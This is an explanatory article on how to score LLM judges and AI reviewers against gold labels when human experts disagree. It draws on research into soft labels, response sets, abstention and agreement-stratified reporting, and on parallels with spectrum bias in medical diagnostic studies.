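The share of items that split a panel does not determine c. If three experts split on 30% of reports, every split could be a slip on a clear report, and c would be zero. If there were no slips and every contested report divided experts 70–30, each would split the panel 63% of the time, and c would be 0.30/0.63, or 48%. With a 23-point gap between clear and contested reports, the reported accuracy could therefore overstate accuracy in use by anywhere from zero to 11 points.

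## How can an evaluator be scored where no single answer is agreed?

Keeping contested items in the gold set avoids the overstated accuracy that comes from dropping them, but the tester must then choose what to score the evaluator against. The reference could be one expert's verdict, a panel's majority verdict, the split of votes, or every verdict that experts consider reasonable. This choice can greatly change an evaluator's score, and sometimes changes which evaluator scores highest.

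### One report that splits experts 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of all suitable experts would mark a report acceptable and 40% would mark it unacceptable. The simplest reference is one expert picked at random. If the AI reviewer marks the report acceptable with probability q, its expected agreement with that expert is

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This reaches its maximum of 60% when q is 1, so no evaluator can do better on this report. A second expert picked at random would agree with the first only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

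Contested items therefore limit the score an evaluator can expect on a whole test. If experts are unanimous on 70% of the consultancy's reports and split 60 to 40 on the rest, a reviewer can expect to agree with a random expert at most 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 88%, of the time. A reviewer that scores 85% on such a test is therefore only three points below the highest expected score, though it is fifteen points below 100%.

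Many testers use a panel's majority instead. Imagine an evaluator that always knows which verdict most experts in the wider population would give. On the 60–40 report it always answers "acceptable", but a panel of five will sometimes contain three or more of the dissenters. The chance that at least three of five experts choose "acceptable" is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

So this evaluator scores about 68% on such reports. It loses the other 32 points entirely because of who happened to be on the panel. Two separate panels of five would give the same report different gold labels 43% of the time.

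A larger panel reduces the role of luck in the score. The same evaluator would score about 85% against the majority of 25 experts and 98% against the majority of 101. But on each report, 40% of experts would still reject its verdict. A score against a large panel's majority measures how well an evaluator predicts the majority view, but is a poor measure of how many people would accept its verdicts.

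### Scoring against the split itself

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each verdict. The soft label for this report is 0.6 acceptable and 0.4 unacceptable. An evaluator has to give probabilities too if it is to be scored against a soft label. Testers can ask an LLM judge for its probabilities, or run it many times on the same item and count its verdicts.

They then need a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a reviewer that gives "acceptable" a 90% chance, it is (0.3 + 0.3)/2, or 0.3. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence punishes misplaced certainty more heavily. With h for the experts' share and j for the judge's probability, it is the sum of h × ln(h/j) over the verdicts:

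0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

| Reviewer's probability of "acceptable" | Its verdict if it must pick one | Experts who agree with that verdict | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Acceptable | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | Acceptable | 60% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 100% | Acceptable | 60% | 0.40 | Infinite |
| 45% | Unacceptable | 40% | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The first three reviewers would make the same decision, but their distances from the experts' split differ greatly. The last reviewer is closer to that split than the second, yet fewer experts would accept its verdict. Distance is a suitable score when someone will use the evaluator's probabilities, for instance to decide which reports to reread, but it can mislead when only the final verdict matters.

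Small panels also make soft labels unreliable. Five experts drawn for this report would split three to two in favour only 35% of the time, and would be unanimous 9% of the time. Even a reviewer that gave exactly 60% would have an average total variation distance of 0.17 from the votes of such panels.

Strictly proper scoring rules get around this when a test has many items. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a rule gives its best expected score only to an evaluator whose probabilities equal the true ones. One such rule is squared error, the squared difference between the evaluator's probability that an item is acceptable and a single random expert's verdict, written as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. If 60% of experts would accept an item, an evaluator that gives 60% has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4²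 + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, and one that gives 90% has an expected squared error of 0.33. The experts' disagreement adds 0.24 to both, so it doesn't change which evaluator does better on average. One label per item can therefore be enough to compare evaluators, if there are enough items.

### Estimating each annotator's stable opinion

A soft label treats every vote as an opinion, but some votes are mistakes. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to remove the mistakes and keep the real disagreement. They also object to using soft labels to test systems that have to act. A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, so a model that perfectly reproduces how the votes split may still make decisions that many users reject.

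Their method scores a verdict against each annotator's "primary label", the label that person would give most often if they could label the same item repeatedly without remembering earlier answers. They applied it to a collection of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which four to ten people marked each comment toxic or not. The method works in four steps.

First, they estimate how often an annotator's answer departs from that person's primary label. The Jigsaw data contains about 100,000 cases in which someone labelled the same comment twice. If p is the chance of such a departure, or flip, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip. The rate of self-disagreement is therefore r = 2p(1 − p), which gives

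p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Annotators flip their labels less often on clear comments than on borderline ones, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how much annotators disagreed and estimated the flip rate, p, for each group. In one group of closely divided comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 17.6%.

Second, they correct the votes. Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. With two possible labels, the share whose stable opinion is "toxic" is

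(observed share − p) / (1 − 2p) = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) ≈ 0.65

The correction shrinks the minority from 40% to about 35%. It would remove the minority entirely on a comment with one dissenter in ten and a flip rate of 10% or more.

Third, they draw about ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares. Finally, they compare the model's verdict with each of those labels, so a verdict that 65% of annotators agree with gets roughly 65% of the credit.

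Gordon and colleagues measured how well a model built on a popular design detected toxic comments. Its ROC AUC was 0.973 against the usual single labels and 0.726 against the annotators' stable opinions. ROC AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of toxic labels the model detected also fell, from 83% to 50%.

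Little of that drop is due to this particular model. A hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's verdict has a ROC AUC of 1.0 against single labels but only 0.734 against stable opinions. Gordon and colleagues call this the best score any classifier could reach. It is more exactly a benchmark for yes-or-no verdicts, because a system that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score higher.

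The same classifier, which always predicts the majority's label for each item, reached 62.6% accuracy on judging the credibility of climate news articles, 79.5% on rating adult content, and 99.7% on identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Single labels are a good enough reference for tasks like the last one, where people nearly all agree.

These results depend on how well the flip rate is estimated. For toxicity, the majority classifier scores 0.697 if every vote is treated as a stable opinion, and 0.806 if the flip rate comes from a statistical model that predicts each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators. This is the method for datasets with no repeated labels. Gordon and colleagues also checked the correction on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. The correction moved measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the accuracy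 calculated from those annotators' most frequent answers, so a lot of noise probably remained.

The method also assumes that each annotator finds only one answer acceptable. Someone who labels a comment toxic two times out of three may find either label acceptable, but a model that gives the less frequent one gets no credit for that annotator. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and repeated labelling can't remove it because the annotator still has to choose one option each time.

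### What a forced choice leaves out

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of rating format as central to the problem. A forced-choice format requires the rater to pick exactly one option, while a response-set format has the rater pick every reasonable option. The experts in *DRIP-R* did the latter when they marked all the plausible outcomes of a customer's request.

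The 60–40 vote on the consultancy's report could come from two different groups of experts. In one group, 60% consider "acceptable" the only reasonable verdict and 40% consider "unacceptable" the only one. In the other, 20% consider "acceptable" the only reasonable verdict and 80% find both reasonable. If that 80% split evenly when forced to choose one, "acceptable" again gets 60% of the vote (20% + 40%).

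In the first group, 60% of experts would accept the verdict "acceptable" and 40% would accept "unacceptable". In the second group, the figures are 100% and 80%. Guerdan and colleagues compare judges with such shares by squared error, the sum of the squared differences for each option. The table shows this calculation for two possible judges.

| Group of experts | Forced-choice vote | Error of a judge that accepts only "acceptable" | Error of a judge that accepts both verdicts |
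|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees one reasonable verdict | 60–40 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 |
| Most see two reasonable verdicts | 60–40 | 0² + 0.8² = 0.64 | 0² + 0.2² = 0.04 |

The first judge is better for one group and the second is far better for the other, although the votes are identical, so a tester who has only the votes can't tell which judge to prefer.

More votes won't help. Let a be the share of experts who find only "acceptable" reasonable, b the share who find both reasonable, and f the chance that someone in the second category picks "acceptable" when forced. The vote for "acceptable" is then

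a + f × b

Even if the tester knew f, many pairs of a and b would satisfy this single equation. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, when raters make no slips, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every response set a rater could hold corresponds to exactly one option on the form. A yes-or-no form is not fully specified because it has no option for "both are reasonable". Adding "maybe" fixes this if and only if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

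### Choosing a different evaluator

Guerdan and colleagues then tested whether this matters when choosing among several LLM judges. The August 2025 version of their paper covers 11 rating tasks of 200 items each, including toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. Eight commercial models served as judges, each rating every item ten times in each format.

They ranked the judges by common measures of agreement with human forced choices, then tested the top-ranked judge on two practical tasks. One was filtering, where the judge should block the same outputs people would. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are toxic. For both tasks, they counted an item as having the property if enough raters would include the property's label in their response sets.

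Scoring judges against the majority vote can rank them wrongly. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment harmless and 40% call it toxic, but 30% of those who call it harmless would also consider "toxic" reasonable. Then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%, accept the label "toxic". If a website blocks any comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic, it should block this one. A judge that labels the comment toxic therefore makes the right decision but scores lower on it than a judge that labels it harmless.

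On toxicity, forced choice ranked the best judge seventh out of eight, and the judge it ranked first did 30% worse. An earlier version of the study, with five models, reported a 34% loss. In another task, rating the fluency of summaries, one standard measure picked GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at estimating how many summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error to the estimate.

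On one of the inference tasks, the same judge came out best on both a forced-choice measure and the practical job. Problems arose when judges and people handled "both are reasonable" differently. On fluency, judges that had picked the negative label would also accept the positive one about 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

The toxicity result shows what can happen but is a poor guide to how often it does, for two reasons. The comments were chosen for low agreement, so an ordinary sample would probably show a smaller effect. The existing datasets also held only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They assumed that some share of the people who chose "harmless" would also have accepted "toxic", and repeated the analysis for a range of shares. They didn't allow for people who chose "toxic" but would also have accepted "harmless". Real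 response sets might change the size or direction of the effect.

Still, the mathematical result doesn't depend on the simulation, and the practical lesson is easy to apply. Guerdan and colleagues recommend rewriting the task so that raters know what to do when two answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets and comparing them with the judge's by squared error. Testers who already have a large set of forced choices can ask raters for both formats on a small part of it and use those answers to estimate the response sets for the rest. In the experiments, 100 to 200 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing exactly how forced choices related to response sets. However, the simulation made this estimate easier by using the same relationship for every item in a task.

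Response sets are more work for raters, who have to consider each option instead of stopping at the first good one. Scoring them also takes care, because a judge can too easily earn credit on contested items if matching any rater's response set is enough. Squared error avoids this by penalising a judge for accepting verdicts that few raters accept.

### "Contested" as a verdict

A "maybe" option lets the evaluator flag an item as contested. In practice, the evaluator usually abstains and passes the item to a person or a stronger model. The consultancy could let its reviewer decide the clear reports and send the others to an expert.

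*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for deciding when an LLM judge should abstain from comparing two answers. The method has the model imitate several different annotators and uses the level of agreement among the imitations as a confidence score. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method uses comparisons that people have already labelled to set the confidence threshold below which the judge abstains.

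The procedure starts with a very high threshold, so the judge decides only the items on which it is most confident. It then lowers the threshold step by step, as long as agreement above the threshold meets the target with a chosen level of statistical certainty. For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 10 of 200 items above the threshold, the true disagreement rate is below about 8% with 95% confidence, and the threshold passes. With 5 disagreements in 100 items, the observed rate is the same, but the upper limit is just over 10%, so the threshold fails.

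Jung and colleagues use several models in sequence, starting with the cheapest. An item moves to a stronger model only when the current one isn't confident enough, and gets no verdict if none of them is. They report that, on a set of chatbot comparisons, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement with people while giving verdicts on almost 80% of the items. GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement on the same set. The guarantee holds for new items that resemble the labelled ones. It covers average agreement across all the items that get a verdict, so agreement on the contested ones among them may be much lower.

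Which items the judge passes to a person depends on the labels used to set its confidence. If each label comes from one randomly chosen expert, a judge with accurate confidence will be at most 60% confident on the report that splits experts 60–40, so with a 90% threshold it will pass that report to a person. If the labels come from the majority vote of a large panel, the same judge's confidence may be close to 100%, and it may decide the report itself.

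Tao and colleagues show how confidence goes wrong in the second case. They study temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. In an artificial dataset, two groups of items had clear labels and a third had a 70–30 split between two labels. The majority label for the third group was always the same, so correcting the model against majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made it more confident.

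The correction shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, which is the usual check. Measured against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split, the gap grew from 6.26% to 9.64%, and most of the remaining error was in the contested group. A tester who looked only at majority labels would have concluded that the correction had worked.

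The remedy is to correct confidence against the vote shares instead. On two datasets with real votes and two medical image datasets with simulated votes, the best version reduced the gap by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Setting the temperature with one randomly chosen annotator's label per item worked as well as using the full vote shares, so a team doesn't need large panels. The experiments used ordinary image and text classifiers, so they don't show how well the remedy works for LLM judges' confidence scores.

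An evaluator can also answer with a set of verdicts meant to contain the right one, say, 90% of the time, but the same problem arises. Tao and colleagues cite research on skin conditions in which sets built from majority labels contained an individual expert's answer up to 10 percentage points less often than intended.

### Could an evaluator escalate everything?

If abstaining never counts as a mistake, an evaluator can avoid all error by passing every item to a person, which would make it useless. The accuracy of an evaluator that can abstain therefore means little without its coverage (the share of items on which it gives a verdict) and the time and money needed to handle the rest.

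Suppose the consultancy has 1,000 reports. Of these, 700 are clear, and experts split 60 to 40 on each of the other 300. The reviewer is right on 90% of the clear reports and agrees with a random expert on 60% of the contested ones. The table compares four policies and counts each disagreement as a wrong verdict. It measures expert effort in readings, one for each escalated report.

| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy of the verdicts given | Wrong verdicts | Cost if a wrong verdict costs 5 readings | Cost if it costs 20 readings |
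|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 100% | 81% | 190 | 950 | 3,800 |
| Escalate 300 reports at random | 70% | 81% | 133 | 965 | 2,960 |
| Escalate 250 contested and 50 clear reports | 70% | 88% | 85 | 725 | 2,000 |
| Escalate everything | 0% | None given | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The second and third policies have the same coverage, but only the third raises accuracy, because it escalates the reports that the reviewer is likely to get wrong. Comparing a reviewer with random escalation at the same coverage is a simple test of whether the reviewer can recognise contested reports.

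Escalating everything is the worst policy when a wrong verdict is as bad as five extra readings and the best when it is as bad as 20. In the second case, the consultancy has learned that this reviewer isn't good enough for the job. If a wrong verdict is as bad as w extra readings, escalating a report is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong verdict is above 1/w, which is 20% in the first case and 5% in the second. A 60–40 report exceeds both thresholds.

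The table makes escalation look better than it is because it assumes that one reading settles a report. On a 60–40 report, one expert agrees with another only 52% of the time, so sending it to a single person replaces the reviewer's verdict with one that is no more widely shared. If every escalated report needs three readings and a wrong verdict counts as five, the third policy's total is 1,325 readings, and escalating nothing has the lowest total. It may be better to use escalation to have someone with authority set the standard, so that one ruling settles many similar reports.

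None of this is visible in a gold set of only the 700 clear reports. On that set, the reviewer that escalates nothing would score 90% at full coverage. The reviewer that escalates 250 contested and 50 clear reports would also score 90%, but at 93% coverage, so it would look slightly worse.

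## When does dropping contested items give a truer picture?

Dropping contested items gives a truer picture of whether an evaluator gets clear cases right. Including them can hide failures on clear cases, because people disagree so much on contested items that even a poor evaluator can look as reliable as a person.

### Where a judge looks most human

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared LLM judges with people at different levels of human agreement. One comparison used MNLI's entailment task, with five human labels for each pair of sentences. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each pair 20 times, and its most common label counted as its verdict.

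| How the five annotators voted | Share of pairs | Annotators who chose the majority label | Judge matches the majority label | Judge's shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 58% | 100% | 89% | 11 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 60% | 61% | −1 |
| All pairs | 100% | 88% | 82% | 7 (before rounding) |

A unanimity filter would raise the judge's reported accuracy from 82% to 89%, but it would also show that the judge was wrong on about one in nine pairs that no annotator disputed. That is easy to miss in the pooled results, where the judge seems slightly better than a person. Krippendorff's alpha on the pooled pairs was 0.70 among the annotators and 0.72 between the judge and their majority. On the unanimous pairs, the figures were 1.00 and 0.83.

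Part of this pattern comes from the way Elangovan and colleagues measured it. Annotators who all agree match their own majority 100% of the time by definition, so any mistake by the judge counts as a shortfall. It is fairer to set one annotator aside and look at the pairs on which the other four agree. In every 100 pairs, these are the 58 unanimous ones and the fifth of the 25 lone-dissenter pairs in which the dissenter is the annotator set aside, or 63 in total. The fifth annotator agrees with the other four on 58 of the 63, or 92%, and the judge agrees with them on about 88%, so the shortfall is about 4 points instead of 11. On SNLI, the same calculation reduces the shortfall from 20 points to about 11.

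The pooled alphas are also hard to compare, because they measure annotators' agreement with one another but the judge's agreement with the majority. When four of five annotators agree, only six of the ten pairs of annotators match, while a judge that matches the majority gets full credit.

### A coin as the third annotator

Elangovan and colleagues simulated items with two human labels and one random label to show how disagreement between people can make a bad evaluator look better than it is. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no item, any third label matches exactly one of them. If they disagree on half of the items, the random label matches each of them 50% of the time, which is as often as they match each other.

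The consultancy's reports show the same effect. Suppose the AI reviewer matches the three experts on 126 of the 140 reports on which they agreed, and sides with the majority on 39 of the 60 on which they disagreed. The figures in the table come from setting each expert aside in turn, comparing that expert, the reviewer and a coin flip with the other two experts, and averaging the results.

| Verdicts of the other two experts | Reports | Third expert's agreement with each | Reviewer's agreement | Coin's agreement |
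|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 160 | 87.5% | 86.9% | 50% |
| Different | 40 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All reports | 200 | 80% | 79.5% | 50% |

On the 40 reports where the other two experts differ, the reviewer, an expert and a coin flip all score 50%, so these reports can't show which is more accurate. The more of them a test contains, the closer the three overall scores will be.

The same problem affects the test in *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test takes three human labels per item, swaps one for the model's label and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls, repeating this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the model passes if, with 95% confidence, the fall is smaller than a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1. This margin widens as human agreement falls, from 0.02 at an alpha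 of 0.80 to 0.095 at an alpha of 0.05.

A random label spoils two of the three pairs on the panel, so it lowers alpha by about two thirds. If the human alpha is A, a random model's loss is smaller than the margin when

(2/3) × A < 0.1 × (1 − A), so A < 0.13

To pass, the random model needs a human alpha slightly lower than this, because the test also allows for sampling error. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, it never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when the alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2.

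The test works well where people agree. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on a set of photographs with known correct labels and a human alpha of 0.88. Nine combinations were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of those passed. None of the other 36 did. When people chose the more natural of two computer-generated voices, their alpha was 0.01. A model that passes there would do little harm to the labels, but those labels already reflect hardly any shared judgement.

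A claim that a judge is as good as people means little unless we know how much people agree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* reports a kappa of 0.395 between two annotators and kappas of 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and people. It concludes that most of the errors come from ambiguous labels, not a systematic failure of the judge. That may be right, but the comparison covers only 30 items, and a mediocre judge could get similar figures when people disagree this much.

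*ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, reports that its judge matched 72.4% of human choices between two versions, excluding cases the person called a tie. On 154 pairs with more than one annotator, people agreed with one another only 59.1% of the time. If that figure includes ties, it should be compared with the judge's agreement when ties are counted, which was only 51% to 53%.

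In extreme cases there is no usable reference. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, human raters had a kappa of 0.17. The paper concludes that no judge can be validated "against a reference that does not exist". Two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but their agreement doesn't supply the missing reference, because models can share habits that people don't.

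### What clean items reveal

Disputed items are also a good place to look for wrong labels. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They read every question that at least one of several models had got wrong, corrected wrong answers, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which reduced 3,662 questions to 3,000. One removed problem mentioned ten cattle stalls and then divided the cows among twenty. These benchmarks test models that answer questions, but wrong labels cause the same trouble in tests of evaluators.

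On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions or labels. The rest were real, and some were surprisingly basic. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models tested, all leading models in early 2025, misidentified what "it" was. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. A developer who assumes that the last 5% of errors are noise would have no reason to look for such a pattern.

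This is a strong argument for removing defective items, but a weaker one for removing every item that annotators disagree on. Vendrow and colleagues read each question before deciding what was wrong with it, whereas a consensus filter can discard a sound question because one annotator made a mistake. They also define reliability as answering clear questions correctly, so a perfect score on their cleaned benchmarks is evidence of that kind of reliability, but not of how a model handles ambiguous questions.

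A judge's failure on a clean item is also easier to interpret. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated chatbot responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. If a judge differs substantially from such a group, disagreement among the raters is unlikely to be the main reason. Elangovan and colleagues give an SNLI example in which the first sentence describes three women in dress suits walking by a building and the second says that three women are travelling by foot. All five annotators thought that the second follows from the first, but a small Llama model answered that it could not tell.

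Even then, the fault may lie in the instructions. In another of their examples, one sentence has two women embracing and the other has men fighting outside a deli. All five annotators called this a contradiction, presumably because they assumed that both sentences described the same scene. The model's prompt didn't include that assumption, and without it "neutral", the model's answer, is reasonable. One more line in the prompt might fix many such errors, so when a model fails on a clear item, it makes sense to check the whole set-up before rejecting the model.

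Dropping contested items also makes rankings more stable. Elangovan and colleagues compared three judges on news summaries that three experts had also rated for relevance from 1 to 5. When the experts gave three different ratings, the best judge depended on the reference. Mistral Large came first against the experts' median rating and Claude 3 Sonnet against a single expert's. In a second set of single-expert comparisons, G-Eval, a GPT-4-based method, came first. When the experts agreed, the median and the single rating were identical, so the choice of reference couldn't affect the ranking. But a stable ranking on clear items can still be wrong for the job, as with reviewers X and Y earlier.

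### Do clean items give more information per label?

Wrong gold labels make the measured difference between evaluators smaller than the real one. By the earlier formula for measured accuracy, labels that are right with probability g multiply the real difference by 2g − 1. If one reviewer is right on 90% of reports and another on 80%, the measured difference is 10 points with perfect labels but only 4 points with labels that are right 70% of the time. To detect the difference with the same confidence, the tester then needs roughly six times as many reports (10/4 squared).

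That favours clean items only if the labels on discarded items cost nothing. The consultancy paid for 600 labels, three for each of 200 reports, and keeping only the reports with unanimous labels leaves 140. For the same money, it could have had 600 reports with one label each. If each expert is right 89% of the time, each of those reports gives (2 × 0.89 − 1)², or about 61%, of the information of a perfectly labelled one, so together they are worth about 365 clean reports. Single labels are the better buy as long as an expert is right more than about 74% of the time.

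This comparison assumes that finding and grading extra reports takes little effort and that the difference between the reviewers is the same on all reports. Single labels also can't show which reports are contested, so a team that wants to know how its reviewer does on both contested and uncontested reports needs several labels for at least part of the sample.

These arguments support filtering for one purpose, checking that an evaluator meets a minimum standard. If the consultancy's reviewer often accepts reports that every expert rejects, it isn't ready, however it handles contested ones. It is worth testing on contested reports if it handles all the clear ones correctly.

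### Reporting results by level of agreement

A filtered test overstates how often an evaluator will be right across the full case mix, while a pooled comparison can overstate how close the evaluator is to human performance. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement, which makes both problems visible. The MNLI table shows both the fall from 89% to 61% and the judge's errors on unanimous pairs.

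Separate results also make it easier to compare different tests. Elangovan and colleagues looked at an LLM judge, Llama 3 70B, on two tasks with three annotators each. It matched the majority 97% of the time on whether chatbot replies were understandable and 87% of the time on whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. Most of this difference arose because more of the summaries were contested. The annotators were unanimous on 97% of the replies but only 66% of the summaries, and on those unanimous items the judge scored 97% and 94%. The 97% on replies may not show much skill, because chance-corrected agreement was about zero, which can happen when nearly every reply gets the same label.

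Filtering can even lower a reported score. The same judge labelled 350 chatbot conversations for safety, each also labelled by at least 100 people. It matched the most common human answer on 39% of all the conversations, 43% of those that divided people most, and 34% of those where at least 80% of people agreed. Keeping only the high-agreement conversations would have lowered its score from 39% to 34%. The lower score would have been fairer, because the judge was failing where people had the least doubt. A filter that required unanimity would have removed every conversation.

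However, small groups of items can give misleading results. When GPT-4 compared answers from two chatbots, Claude and GPT-3.5, it matched the human majority on 8 of 14 unanimous comparisons (57%) and on 16 of 21 more divided ones (76%). With 14 items, the sampling error is about 26 points either way, so the higher match rate on divided comparisons could easily be chance. Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 items in each group.

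If 30% of reports are contested, a random sample would need more than 800 reports to include 250 contested ones. Testers need fewer labels if they deliberately collect extra contested items, then weight each group's accuracy by its share of real use to get an overall figure. They also need to keep every annotator's label, since a gold set with only majority labels can't be divided by agreement later. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected five people's ratings for each of about 30,000 chatbot replies. With ratings like these, testers can report how well a judge does both where all five people agreed and where they were divided.

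## How do medicine and professional examinations treat cases that experts dispute?

Medical researchers have known since the 1970s that a diagnostic test can look more accurate than it is if its evaluation leaves out the hard cases. Their guidelines now treat such exclusions as a source of bias, but many studies still make them, including studies of AI systems that read lung scans. Some examinations for medical staff admit only cases on which experts agree, while others keep disputed cases and give partial credit.

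### Clear disease and clear health

Medical researchers usually describe a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. For the consultancy's AI reviewer, sensitivity would be the share of unacceptable reports it rejects, and specificity the share of acceptable reports it passes.

Both figures depend on who takes part in the study. Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced cancers but only 60% of early ones. A study of patients with advanced cancer would report a sensitivity of 95%. In a clinic where 30% of cancers are advanced, sensitivity would be 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60%, or 70.5%. Specificity can change too, because healthy volunteers may cause fewer false alarms than patients with an illness that resembles cancer.

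In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that studies may misrepresent a test's performance in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease, as *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* recounts. Later researchers named this spectrum bias. Some prefer "spectrum effect" because, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group, and the error lies in applying it to a wider one.

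Several large analyses have measured the effect by comparing studies with different designs. They use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. For a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, it is

(0.8 / 0.2) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 16

In a 1999 analysis of 184 studies of 218 tests, studies that compared people known to have a disease with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, tripling the ratio from 16 to 48 would raise both to about 87%.

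A 2006 analysis of 487 studies found ratios 4.9 times as high in those that compared severe cases with healthy people, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the result is compatible with no effect. Only five studies used that design, and they came from two groups of studies, one on bacterial infection and the other on alcohol abuse. The overestimate was severe in the first group and much smaller in the second. A larger analysis of 705 studies found no statistically significant effect from using separate groups of patients and controls, and the effects varied widely between tests.

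Medical AI studies with healthy controls can also report lower accuracy than those whose controls have other diseases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pools studies of AI systems that look for dying bone in the hip. Sensitivity was 89% and specificity 93% in eight studies with healthy controls, compared with 95% and 96% in four studies whose controls had other diseases. The studies tested different systems, so this doesn't mean that sick controls are easier to classify, but a study's design alone doesn't show the direction of the bias.

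Studies that compare severe cases with healthy people resemble consensus filters, because both tend to exclude borderline cases. But such studies can also leave out mild cases that every doctor would diagnose correctly, and a consensus filter can remove a severe case because experts disagree about its cause. The threefold increase is therefore not an estimate of a consensus filter's effect.

The 2006 analysis also found a result that may be more relevant. Studies that didn't enrol every eligible patient in turn had diagnostic odds ratios 1.5 times as high as those that did (1.0 to 2.1). This may be because researchers left out complicated patients, though leaving out the most obvious cases would have the opposite effect.

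### Patients who are hard to diagnose

*QUADAS-2*, a checklist for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes the question "Did the study avoid inappropriate exclusions?" According to its guidance, leaving out "difficult to diagnose" patients may make a test look too accurate. In a review of a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis, for example, sensitivity was higher in studies of patients with confirmed diagnoses than in studies that also included suspected but unconfirmed cases. Leaving out patients with obvious warning signs can make a test look less accurate than it is.

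The checklist also covers patients who are lost later in a study. Reviewers draw a flow diagram of how patients moved through the study and check whether the final analysis includes everyone recruited. According to the University of Bristol, a revised version, QUADAS-3, was published in February 2026. Reviewers using it define the ideal accuracy trial for their question before they judge actual studies, which makes it easier to see which patients a study left out.

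A separate problem arises when the test itself gives no clear answer. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) explain how to report such results, using a study of CT scans for bladder cancer as an example. The scans were inconclusive for 111 patients, or 15%. The table shows two ways of handling these results.

| Treatment of inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results that are correct |
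|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Excluding these 111 patients makes the scan look nearly perfect. Counting them as positive is more realistic if the scan is meant to replace an initial bladder examination, because doctors would still have to examine them further. The published rates imply that about 100 of them had no cancer, so most of those further examinations would have been unnecessary.

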